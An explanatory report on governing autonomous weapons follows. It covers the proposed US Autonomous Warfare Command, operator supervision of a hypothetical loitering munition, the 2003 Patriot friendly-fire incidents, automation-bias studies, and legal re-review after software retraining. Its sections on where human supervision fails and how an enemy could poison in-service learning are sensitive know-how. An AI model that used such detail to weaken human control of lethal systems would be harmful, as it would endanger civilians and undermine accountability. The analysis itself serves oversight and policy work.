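On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to drive the American shift to these weapons. The armed forces already have 11 combatant commands, each responsible for a region or a task, and last added one in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The new command would build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that Hegseth promised it "service-like authorities", meaning powers over money and equipment like those of the Army or Navy.

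Project Agincourt, the team preparing the command, set its deadlines in a memorandum of 30 November. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists them:

- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- by 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's powers
- by 7 January 2027, send the president a name for commander
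- by 1 October 2027, have the command able to begin work

Congress may not provide the law or the money in time. The president can create the command and notify Congress within 60 days, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, although Vincent writes that a new combatant command must be authorised by statute. Either way, the Senate has to confirm the commander, and the buying powers Hegseth described may need legislation. Section 917 of the Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with more limited buying powers, but only the Senate version included it. In early December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the chair of the House Armed Services Committee had signalled trouble for the plan. If Congress passes nothing, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memorandum.

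The start-up money was supposed to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt. The Pentagon had asked for $54 billion of the bill's $350 billion or more to go to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which Hegseth said would help launch the command. In November Mike Rogers, chair of the House Armed Services Committee, said a bill of that size "is not going to happen" and thought about $100 billion for defence was more likely to pass, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Says $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill ‘Not Going To Happen’*. If lawmakers cut every item in proportion, the group would receive about $15 billion. Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path* reports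 that by December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, had acknowledged that the bill would probably not pass and was looking for "different vehicles".

The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Insiders Call BS on Hegseth’s Big Project* quotes Mark Cancian of CSIS, who points out that combatant commands usually operate forces, whereas the proposed command would mainly buy equipment. He would prefer something like the Missile Defense Agency, which develops systems and hands them to the services. Critics of the Senate's version argue in Common Dreams' *Have You Even Heard of RASCOM?* that such a command would duplicate existing work and then seek a larger mission.

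A larger mission for the command could change who sets the limits on a launch. If the command only supplies the example munition, the brigade commander still chooses the square and the hour, and the command influences the launch through the controls and default settings it buys. If it also ran the launches, a distant headquarters would make those choices. Cancian calls central control of the services' drone operations "a very bad idea" because drones have to work closely with the troops around them. Those troops are also more likely to know about recent local changes, such as the start of a harvest. The November memorandum leaves the command's role unclear, because its mission statement includes both building unmanned systems and delivering "persistent combat power".

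The command's place in the Pentagon also affects approval. The office that leads the preparations directs the buying and fielding of most American unmanned systems. Under the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, its director reports to the deputy secretary. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, so if the office wanted to skip the review to save time, it would ask its own superior.

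### Whether command already amounts to control

Defenders of autonomous weapons can point out that a general controls a battalion through orders, training and discipline, without seeing every shot. Hardly anyone says the battalion is out of control because its commander is 50 kilometres away. On this view, a commander who has limited a munition to one map square, one half-hour period and one class of target controls it at least as firmly, because it will not panic, loot or take revenge.

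Opponents reply that soldiers can understand an order and refuse it if it is unlawful. Refusal alone is a weak safeguard, because it takes courage and a soldier under fire may not know enough to judge whether an order is lawful. Understanding the order helps far more often. A gunner ordered to destroy the tanks on a road may see a bus between them, hold fire and report back, even though nobody mentioned buses. The munition will avoid attacking the bus only if its software classifies it correctly, and even then it will attack a tank beside the bus.

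People who understand their orders still make terrible mistakes. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of US Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers. Ramos immediately told the commander it was "my decision and my responsibility".

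Ramos concludes that people must keep the decision to kill in close ground combat, because software calculates probabilities and does not judge. The story only partly supports this. Skilled people used their judgment and got it wrong, and Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between the reports might have changed the outcome. The story is better evidence that a commander depends on other people's information, whether a person or a machine fires. Ramos also accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean. Such places have few bystanders, and the example munition's calculated share of wrong targets is also lowest there.

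The comparison with a battalion fails mainly because the munition's behaviour is harder to predict. A general can ask the battalion's commander what the troops will do if refugees appear on the road, and the answer will guide the troops in situations neither officer thought of. A commander launching the munition has only test results, which cover the conditions evaluators tried. Setting limits before launch therefore gives real control when the commander can foresee what the munition will meet. A commander can do that fairly well before dawn, over a small area that a scout drone has just searched. But the commander cannot say whether the munition is more likely to hit a tank or a lorry if it is launched at midday over 100 square kilometres, with a count from the previous evening.

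## Operators who supervise and stop the weapon

The maker could add a radio link, a camera feed and a stop button to the example munition so that an operator can supervise it. During its half hour, this version lists everything its software flags as an armoured vehicle and sends the operator a picture of each. At the end, it dives at a listed vehicle that it can still see and that the operator has not rejected.

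### What the operator needs

A stop button limits the software only if the operator has five other things.

| Need | For the example munition | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A clear picture of the object and its surroundings, and a map of friendly units | The screen shows only a symbol and a label |
| Time | Long enough to study each object before the dive | Logged decisions are much quicker than the same checks in training |
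| Understanding | Knowledge of what the classifier confuses with tanks | The operator cannot name the common mistakes |
| Authority | Permission to stop any attack without asking | Operators call a superior before they press stop |
| A working link | Pictures arrive and commands get through | The log shows stop commands that the munition never acknowledged |

Designers can easily give operators the wrong kind of information. A red symbol marked "armoured vehicle" shows how the classifier labelled the target but gives the operator no means of checking the label. Operators can also have less authority to stop an attack than their orders suggest. If a captain demands an explanation whenever a tank escapes, but never when an attack goes ahead, operators will soon stop fewer attacks.

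### The time budget

At midday each munition flags 13 objects, four of them civilian vehicles. Twelve munitions, each over its own area, flag 156 objects in 30 minutes. If an operator needs 30 seconds per object to study the picture, check the map and decide, checking them all takes 78 minutes. Three operators sharing the work could finish in 26 minutes. A single operator would have less than 12 seconds per object. If that operator still took 30 seconds for each, 96 objects would go unchecked, about 30 of them civilian vehicles.

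Three operators are enough only if the objects arrive at a steady rate. If one munition flags a convoy of 12 lorries in the last minute before it dives, three operators can check only six of them.

An early check also goes out of date. An operator who confirmed a tank after five minutes does not know whether a bus has since stopped beside it, so an operator needs to check each target again just before the munition dives. If the crew launches all twelve munitions together, the twelve final checks come at the same moment. Launching one every two minutes would spread the checks over 22 minutes.

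The dive leaves the operator little time. Suppose it takes ten seconds, the picture reaches the operator one second late, the stop command takes another second to arrive, and the munition needs three seconds to pull up. The operator then has five seconds to decide. That may be enough to react to a bus driving into view, but not to work out whether a blurred shape is a harvester.

The easiest way to give operators more time is to give them fewer objects to check. Before dawn, when the roads are nearly empty, the twelve munitions would flag about 113 objects, and two operators could check them all.

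### The Patriot incidents of 2003

Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that the US Army's Patriot air-defence system fires in semi-automatic mode only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, urged the Army in 1992 to be cautious about the automatic mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

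The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait on 22 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a Patriot crew's radar screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. The system sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

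The software had classified the Tornado partly by its flight path. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have, and were broad enough to fit an aircraft coming in to land. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it had to reach headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

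The Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, says they had less than ten seconds. It is hard to say which figure is right, because the British inquiry had witness statements from both countries and Hawley had studied the American inquiries. But more time would have helped only if the crew used it, and the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The Ministry of Defence found that if they had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

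After this incident, commanders tried to add a human check. They left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, near Karbala, two batteries and a command centre all reported an incoming missile. According to a US Central Command summary cited in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the matching reports made all three crews "increasingly confident", but they had detected an F/A-18 returning to its ship. According to Hawley, however, radar interference had created a false track, and the Patriot interceptor found no missile there and homed in on the F/A-18.

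The accounts also differ on the order to fire. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered two missiles to be launched. In Hawley's version, the officer in charge said "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only that the crews should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. If Hawley is right, the standby procedure failed because the officer did not know, or forgot, what the system would do next. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight. Central Command decided not to discipline anyone.

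The three crews' agreement was weaker evidence than they thought. A scout's report would be a better check for the example munition's operator than the opinion of a colleague who sees the same picture.

The British inquiry made 12 recommendations, including more research into faults in the Tornado's identification equipment and closer coordination between airspace planners and operations staff. The head of the RAF's Strike Command added that every aircraft should test its identification signal with a controller after take-off. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, recommended giving Patriot operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. The Army's inquiry, which Hawley quotes, called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard" and criticised training that relied on "rote drills".

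Mistakes were more likely because friendly flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, or more than 4,000 flights for each engagement. The two mistakes were rare relative to the number of flights, but they made up 18 per cent of the 11 engagements by American batteries. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing in which officials admitted that, after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles, some of the skills operators needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied".

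The Army improved its training slowly. Hawley reports that crews still made similar errors far too often in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. By 2017 instructors were teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

A more recent case shows that operators may fail to stop an attack even when they have a link and several minutes. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after mistaking it for a cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi armed movement, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Someone called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the ship's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost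 five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer despite contrary evidence. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its answer.

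Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under, from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries that Horowitz and Kahn published in 2024. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the participant could change their answer.

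In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials with AI advice, and the public in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials in which the advice was wrong, and after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when they heard that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, which suggests they were weighing its reliability.

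Kahn and colleagues think military education explains some of the difference but cannot prove it, since cadets differ from other young people in many ways. They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but this figure is probably inflated. The cadets' 516 trials are about as many as one would expect if the count included every easier round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with them. Many participants counted as rejecting correct advice may therefore have already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

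Israeli military personnel seemed more inclined to distrust the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 of them used a replica of a real targeting system. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike threatened high collateral damage. A researcher on what appears to be the same project writes in an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but that more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias but warned against relying on a single study.

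Operators can become more willing to approve strikes without getting better at spotting wrong ones. If a fuller explanation makes them trust the munition's classifier more, they become more likely to approve a correct strike on a tank, but also a mistaken strike on a harvester.

Civilian experiments have sometimes found much greater deference to AI. The Houston Herald describes one in which people reversed their first identification of a target about 58 per cent of the time when an AI disagreed with it. That rate covers only disagreements, so it is not directly comparable with the West Point figures.

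None of these results settles how well someone would supervise the example munition. The munition attacks if its operator does nothing, and the West Point experiment, which tested whether people act on bad advice, did not test whether they fail to act when nothing prompts them. The cadets' ten short tasks also did not reproduce a long shift. The general who asked for Hawley's investigation of the Patriot incidents described the operators' problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

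More accurate software may make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people make more of these errors when a machine is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. At midday, nearly a third of the objects the munition flags are civilian, which should keep an operator alert. Before dawn, only about one in 25 is civilian, and an operator who has just seen two dozen tanks in a row may stop looking closely.

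### When the link fails

Hills and buildings interrupt radio links for a few seconds, and jammers can cut them permanently. A munition can wait out a short gap, but after a set time it has to act without the operator. It can return, self-destruct, abort or continue.

| Setting | What the munition does | What the army gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies to a landing area | The attack, some search time, and the safety of people under its route |
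| Self-destruct | Explodes away from any target | The attack and the munition, and fragments may hit people below |
| Abort | Breaks off and comes down without exploding | The attack, and perhaps the software if the enemy finds the wreck |
| Continue | Searches and attacks by itself | The operator's power to stop it |

Returning to the landing area wastes the least but requires fuel and navigation. At 100 kilometres an hour, a munition ten kilometres away must keep six minutes of flight in reserve, a fifth of its half-hour flight time. A jammer that cuts the radio may also disrupt satellite positioning, and an armed munition that cannot determine its position should not try to fly back over its own side's troops. Self-destruction is more reliable than an abort at keeping the classifier out of enemy hands, but the munition needs an empty place to explode. An abort leaves a live warhead on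 the ground for somebody to clear.

Suppose jamming cuts off seven of the twelve munitions at midday, and the commander has set them to continue. Each attacks one of its 13 flagged objects, so on average about two of the seven will hit civilian vehicles. With only five munitions left to supervise, three operators have plenty of time to check everything those five flag, which takes each operator less than 11 minutes, but they can do nothing about the other seven.

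As a compromise between aborting and continuing, a munition that loses contact with its operator could finish an attack on a vehicle the operator had already accepted, and otherwise abort. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, call software that takes over in this way "last mile targeting". The army could still complete many of its attacks, and would give up only the operator's last look at the target. The acceptance should expire after a minute or two, because the munition could otherwise attack a tank that has since driven into a village.

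This compromise works only if the operator has to accept each target. If the munition attacks unless someone objects, it cannot distinguish an operator who has looked and agreed from one who has not looked or whose stop command never arrived. Engineers can solve part of this by having the munition acknowledge every command and by alerting the operator as soon as it stops receiving them. They should also test the stop command under jamming, since one that works on a quiet test range may fail in a war.

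### Whether supervision is more than nominal

Hawley came to doubt that people can reliably supervise highly automated weapons. The US military has long required "positive human control" of such systems without clearly defining it, and Hawley writes that developers often thought little more than a "warm body" at the controls would meet the requirement. With a badly trained crew, an automated system becomes fully automatic in practice. Even well-trained people find it hard to stay watchful for hours, and they lose the skills they need on the rare occasions when they must take over.

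Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* points to a related difficulty, that AI moves sensing, targeting and parts of the judgment into the system. By the time the operator sees 13 flagged objects, the software has already selected them from the 210 vehicles in the square. The operator can reject a harvester flagged by mistake, but won't see a tank that the classifier missed.

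Those who think supervision can work have some evidence too. The West Point cadets resisted bad advice fairly well, and the Patriot crews failed under conditions the Army could have changed, such as missing codes and drills that rewarded speed. Hawley accepts that some organisations stay alert in dangerous work, such as nuclear submarines and air traffic control. Hawley would train operators on difficult cases until they learned when to trust the software and when to question it, and would keep them in the job long enough to become expert.

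Procedures may also help. In The Cove, the Australian officer who described a 90-second decision proposes that operators read out the software's recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising a strike. The officer would also require a second person's approval for riskier strikes. These steps could catch a mistake that a tired operator would miss, but if they added 20 seconds to each check, the 156 objects would need 130 minutes of work and five operators instead of three.

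Kahn and colleagues warn that training operators to resist automation bias will not help much if an army's procedures call for more trust in the software than its accuracy justifies. The Patriot crews had followed such procedures.

An army can measure whether its operators are supervising. At midday about 48 of the 156 flagged objects are civilian, so operators who reject three of them are approving nearly everything. In a real operation nobody may know which objects are civilian, but in an exercise trainers do, and they can vary the number of harvesters and the length of the shift. Trainers should also count the tanks that operators wrongly reject, because an operator who stopped every attack would make no mistakes with harvesters.

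A commander can use this result to judge how far to rely on the operators. Suppose the orders allow one wrong target in ten. If each list has nine armoured vehicles and four civilian ones, operators must reject three of the civilian vehicles and keep all the armoured ones. If they reject only two, two of the remaining 11 targets (18 per cent) are wrong, and the commander has to add operators, send fewer munitions at once or wait for emptier roads.

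## Software that changes after approval

A commander who judges operators by last month's exercise may be misled if the maker has retrained the classifier since then. The munition may now flag different objects, and the operators may be watching for mistakes it no longer makes. Earlier checks go out of date in the same way. The officials who approved the example munition, the lawyer who passed it and the evaluators who measured its error rate all examined one version, for attacks on armoured vehicles, over the terrain in the test plan. Their findings can be relied on for another version, target or place only if somebody has checked that they still hold.

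### Four kinds of change

A software update alters code that engineers wrote, such as the rule that turns the munition back at the edge of its square. Retraining changes the classifier's weights but not that code. If a weapon learns in service, its weights change during operations, without engineers releasing a new version. An army can also send the munition to a new theatre or give it new targets without changing the software.

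| Change | Who should notice | What to retest | New legal review | New senior review in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software update | The program office that releases it | The changed function and all safety features | If it changes what the munition attacks, or how | If the algorithms differ substantially |
| Retrained classifier | The program office and the evaluators | Every kind of object, including those the old version got right | If it makes new or more frequent mistakes | If the algorithms or the expected enemy tricks differ substantially |
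| Learning in service | Engineers who compare the weights with the approved ones | The learned version, before it attacks anything | If it can learn anything the lawyer did not allow for | If it goes beyond what the officials approved |
| New theatre or targets | The commander's planning staff | The munition in that place or against those targets | If the earlier review did not cover them | If they differ substantially from those approved |

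A change of theatre is the easiest change to miss, because the software's digital fingerprint stays the same. Only the launch coordinates change, and the planners who choose them may never have seen the test report.

A retrained classifier can make new mistakes even when its average accuracy stays the same. Suppose the old and new versions each get 9,800 of 10,000 test pictures right. The new one may have corrected 150 old mistakes and made 150 new ones, and all the new ones could be on pictures of ambulances. Evaluators should therefore look at every picture on which the two versions disagree. This applies even when the training data hasn't changed, because the Department of Defense warns in its 2024 test manual that several training runs on the same data can produce different models.

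### What "substantially differ" covers

The US Department of Defense requires a new senior review when a modified weapon falls outside the earlier approval. Under Directive 3000.09, officials should compare the algorithms, the intended missions, environments and targets, and the expected enemy countermeasures. At least one of these must "substantially differ" to require a new review, but the department does not define that phrase.

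The baseline for comparison is the version that the senior officials approved, not the previous version. If each of ten updates raises the munition's error rate on civilian vehicles by a tenth of its current value, no single update looks important, but together they raise the rate from 2 per cent to 5.2 per cent. A program office that compares each version only with the one before will never reach the trigger.

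Officials must record why a weapon is exempt from senior review, but the directive does not require them to record why they judged a change too small to need review, so an inspector may find no record of that decision. The Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group can advise on doubtful cases, but only if a program's officials ask.

It is also unclear whether retraining changes the "algorithms". The test manual defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates a model when someone runs it on data. By that definition, retraining the classifier uses the same algorithm to make a different model, so a program office could argue that the trigger does not apply. But the directive requires testers to confirm that "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which suggests that new data can change the algorithm.

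Retesting has a lower threshold than senior review. After a weapon's first operational tests, any change needs appropriate testing to confirm that it has not weakened a critical safety feature. Testers must also look for new "operating states", which are roughly what the weapon is doing at any moment, such as searching, tracking or diving. If the central test office directs it, testers must examine the weapon's behaviour in each new or altered state. If engineers change which state can follow which, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

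An update might make the munition circle for a second look before it dives. If the software checks the half-hour limit only during the search, the munition could run out of time during the second look and still attack. A test of the new function alone might miss this. Adding a state also increases the number of possible moves between states, from 20 with five states to 30 with six. Retraining, however, usually adds no state, so testers who check only the states will miss a classifier that has started identifying harvesters as targets.

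### When a lawyer has to look again

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and lawyers disagree about how much an old weapon must change to become new. Buchan would require another review only after a material change, such as modifying software that defends a state's own networks so that it can attack the enemy's. Making a drone lighter would not count. Buchan notes that Britain reviews a system again after any change in its use or capability. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons throughout their service. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that an update, retraining or learning that changes behaviour should renew the duty to review, because the system in use is no longer the one the lawyer reviewed.

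American rules set more than one threshold for legally reviewing a changed weapon. A Pentagon directive requires a review of every new or modified weapon. *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, a Lieber Institute article by the Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describes an Army regulation under which soldiers invalidate the original legal opinion only if they substantially change a weapon's intended use or expected effects. The article asks the Army to decide when retraining the software on new enemy tactics counts as a substantial change.

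A change in the error rate would be a better test of whether new software needs a new legal review than the size of the software change. If the lawyer found the munition lawful because it mistook only 2 per cent of civilian vehicles for tanks, a one-line edit that raises the figure to 5 per cent removes the basis for that opinion. A complete rewrite that leaves every result unchanged may need only a short note in the file. Buchan would also require a new review whenever the state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon stays the same.

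### A new camera, new training and a city

Suppose the company that makes the munition's camera stops producing it, and the replacement records finer detail and warmer colours. The classifier was trained on the old camera's pictures, and the test manual lists new sensors among the changes that call for fresh evaluation. The program office may still treat the replacement as a change of parts. Hardware changes are not among the directive's triggers for senior review, and the lawyer's conditions named the warhead and the software version but not the camera. Evaluators could mount both cameras on one aircraft, fly it over the same vehicles and compare the classifier's output. If it makes more mistakes with the new camera, the lawyer has to see the results. If engineers retrain the classifier to suit the new camera, the senior officials may have to see them too.

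The retraining example comes from a US Army symposium in May 2025, where participants imagined an enemy putting tyres on tanks so that sensors failed to recognise them. Suppose this cuts the share of armoured vehicles that the munition detects from 90 to 30 per cent. Engineers retrain the classifier with added pictures of tanks with tyres, and detection returns to 90 per cent. But the classifier has also learned to associate large tyres with tanks, and now flags 5 per cent of civilian vehicles instead of 2 per cent.

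| Midday, with 10 armoured and 200 civilian vehicles | Armoured vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Share of targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old software, no tyres | 9 | 4 | 31 per cent |
| Old software, tanks with tyres | 3 | 4 | 57 per cent |
| Retrained software, tanks with tyres | 9 | 10 | 53 per cent |

Evaluators who test the new version only on tanks will report a complete success, so they have to repeat the tests on civilian vehicles. A lawyer should review the results before anyone launches the new version. The senior officials should also see them, because both the classifier and the enemy's expected countermeasures have changed. Keeping the old software is not safe either, because it still flags four civilian vehicles and now finds so few tanks that more than half its targets are civilian.

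For the third change, the army moves the munition from open steppe to a city without changing the software. Even if the classifier works equally well there, a square with 10 armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian ones would produce 9 correct targets and 40 wrong ones, so 82 per cent of its targets would be wrong. It would probably do worse among walls, shadows and half-hidden cars. The lawyer's conditions already exclude towns, so the move needs a new legal review, which should probably end in refusal.

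The weapon also needs a new senior review before commanders send it to the city. They must use a weapon in a way consistent with its testing and approval, so the old approval would not cover the city. This holds even though a program office might object that the review requirement covers "modified versions" and that nobody has modified anything. An auditor can find a breach by plotting the launch coordinates on a map of the approved terrain.

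### Weapons that learn in service

The example munition does not learn in flight, and it would have little time to benefit from doing so because it destroys itself after half an hour. A more plausible version sends its pictures to a server at brigade headquarters, which retrains the classifier every night and loads it onto the next day's munitions. If the server treats each attack as a correct identification, and a munition destroys a harvester by mistake, the server will train the classifier on a picture of a harvester labeled as a tank. An enemy could also plant misleading objects for the server to learn from.

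Ten brigades retraining their software separately would produce 70 versions a week. Giving each 300 trials would take 21,000 trials a week, which supports Lundgren and Wood's doubts about testing such weapons.

Freezing the software is the simplest answer. The server can still collect pictures and train new classifiers, but no new classifier reaches a munition until evaluators have tested it and an official has released it. This makes updates somewhat slower, but it gives a lawyer a fixed version to assess.

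A reviewer could instead approve limits on what the weapon may learn. For example, it could be allowed to learn to steer more accurately towards a moving tank, but not to attack closer to civilians. The approval would have to cover the weapon's present behaviour and everything it might plausibly learn before the next review. Engineers could enforce one such limit by keeping the approved classifier in the munition and allowing an attack only if both it and the learned classifier identify a tank. Learning could then rule out targets but never add any. The share of wrong targets could still rise. If the learned classifier rejected five of the nine tanks at midday and none of the four civilian vehicles, half the remaining targets would be civilian.

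Continuous review, as in Australia's guide, would let lawyers follow what the weapon learns, but they may see the changes too late. Article 36 requires states to examine a weapon before they use it, and a lawyer who reviews Monday's changes on Friday may find that the changed weapon has already been attacking people for four days. Reviewers would also need access to munitions at the front, where each brigade might have a different version. Lawyers can examine changes before the weapon is used only if, at each review, they also assess what it could learn before the next one.

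Freezing the software is the best choice for the example munition. The army can still issue a new classifier every few days if its evaluators work quickly, so letting the classifier learn without a release would save little time.

### The pressure to update quickly

Slow approval can leave troops with software that the enemy has already learned to defeat. In November 2025 McKee and Colclough wrote that forces should update AI targeting quickly in the field, "sometimes in hours, not weeks or months". They described how each side in Ukraine rapidly answers the other's innovations, and argued that the Army's central review office "cannot possibly keep pace". Their figure of hours comes from the symposium's discussion, not from a count of real updates. Fixes within days are plausible, though, because Ukrainian makers are in direct contact with drone crews. The Straits Times reported that Hegseth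 made the same complaint more broadly on 30 September 2026, saying that war was changing "faster than the process to support it".

The Lieber Institute article suggests letting lawyers in combat units conduct preliminary reviews, delegating some decisions to theatre headquarters, and creating a central board that uses AI to sort urgent cases. The first two call for caution because, according to Buchan, commanders and their legal advisers may lack the expertise to check a weapon against all the law that binds the state, and a team of specialists at home may be the only reliable reviewer.

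A version of the delegation proposal could meet that objection. Specialists would review the basic munition and set measurable limits for later updates, which would have to keep the same targets and terrain and not raise the error rate for any kind of civilian vehicle. A theatre lawyer would then only have to check test results against those limits and send any update outside them back to the specialists. The tyre update would go back because it raised the error rate from 2 to 5 per cent. This would work only if evaluators independent of the maker ran the tests, using pictures the engineers had never seen.

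The Pentagon's memorandum on counter-drone weapons partly addresses changes made after approval. The services will not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk", The St. Kitts Nevis Observer reports. This avoids needless repeat reviews of identical weapons. But officials often need a test to learn whether a change has created a risk, so they should not be able to skip the test by assuming that it hasn't.

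If software is updated quickly, it must also be possible to undo an update quickly. The test manual calls for systems to support automatic alerts and a return to an earlier version or a safer mode if they perform badly in the field. But when the enemy's tanks have tyres on them, the earlier version is also unsafe at midday, so a commander may have to stop launching until a better version arrives.

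### The software instruction of September 2026

AI can now write software updates. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that applies across the Department of War, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to any function critical to safety or security. Developers must treat AI-written code as unverified and remain accountable for it. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed the instruction on 31 August and that it took effect on 8 September.

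This rule suits the code that keeps the munition inside its square, because an engineer can read that code. If an AI tool rewrites 4,000 lines and a careful engineer checks 200 an hour, the review takes 20 hours, and a team that has promised an overnight fix will be tempted to skim. Skimming would be visible in the log's approval times. The rule gives little protection against a badly retrained classifier, since nobody can find a mistake about harvesters by reading the classifier's weights.

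A separate requirement helps more with retraining. For each AI capability, the department's components must set performance benchmarks, meet them before deployment and continuously monitor performance against them in operation. To monitor a munition that has no radio and destroys itself, the army would have to send observation drones after some launches to record what the munition hit.

The instruction also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets that developers use "to generate or test software". Its literal wording covers the AI tool that wrote the code but not necessarily the classifier inside the munition. The test manual partly fills this gap with a request that testers track changes to AI components through model and data versions. The army should keep one record that links each munition's serial number to its software fingerprint, training data, test report,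 legal opinion and approved terrain. If the fingerprint is newer than the legal opinion, someone has to explain why the opinion still applies.

Inspectors should check that record against the munitions in the depot. If 5 per cent of the munitions contain the wrong software version, a random sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 60 has a 95 per cent chance.

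The instruction does not cover software funded from research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. Components can also request exceptions, and the instruction sets no grounds for granting them and no time limit. If a brigade borrows an experimental classifier for a real attack, the instruction applies from then on, but the developers may not have kept any of the records the brigade needs.

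## Responsibility when the weapon kills the wrong people

Investigators most need records of software, orders and approvals after a mistake. Suppose rain delays the launch until half past seven and the crew goes ahead, although the brigade commander approved it based on a traffic count from five in the morning. The example munition dives at a bus and kills 14 passengers. The brigade finds out that afternoon from a video a farmer posted online.

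### The inquiry

The army should first secure the records, because some will not last long. The munition had no radio and destroyed itself, so nobody has a recording of its last seconds. Investigators have the planning computer, the launch log, the scout drone's footage and any fragments on the road. If the planning computer overwrites missions after 48 hours, an officer must copy its data before then. That officer should come from outside the brigade, since its own officers may be at fault, and should also lock away the unused munitions from the same delivery.

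Those munitions help investigators establish which software version the destroyed one carried. Investigators compare their digital fingerprints with the launch log, and then with the version that evaluators tested and the lawyer reviewed. Next they collect every order, from the president's to the captain's, and the time it was given. In this case they need to know whether the approval had an expiry time, and who decided to go ahead after the rain.

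The Cove proposes that after strikes recommended by AI, units file a record that lists the model, its confidence score, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. An army could require a similar record for every launch of an autonomous munition. If the crew files it before anyone knows that the munition killed the wrong people, nobody will yet have a reason to alter the account.

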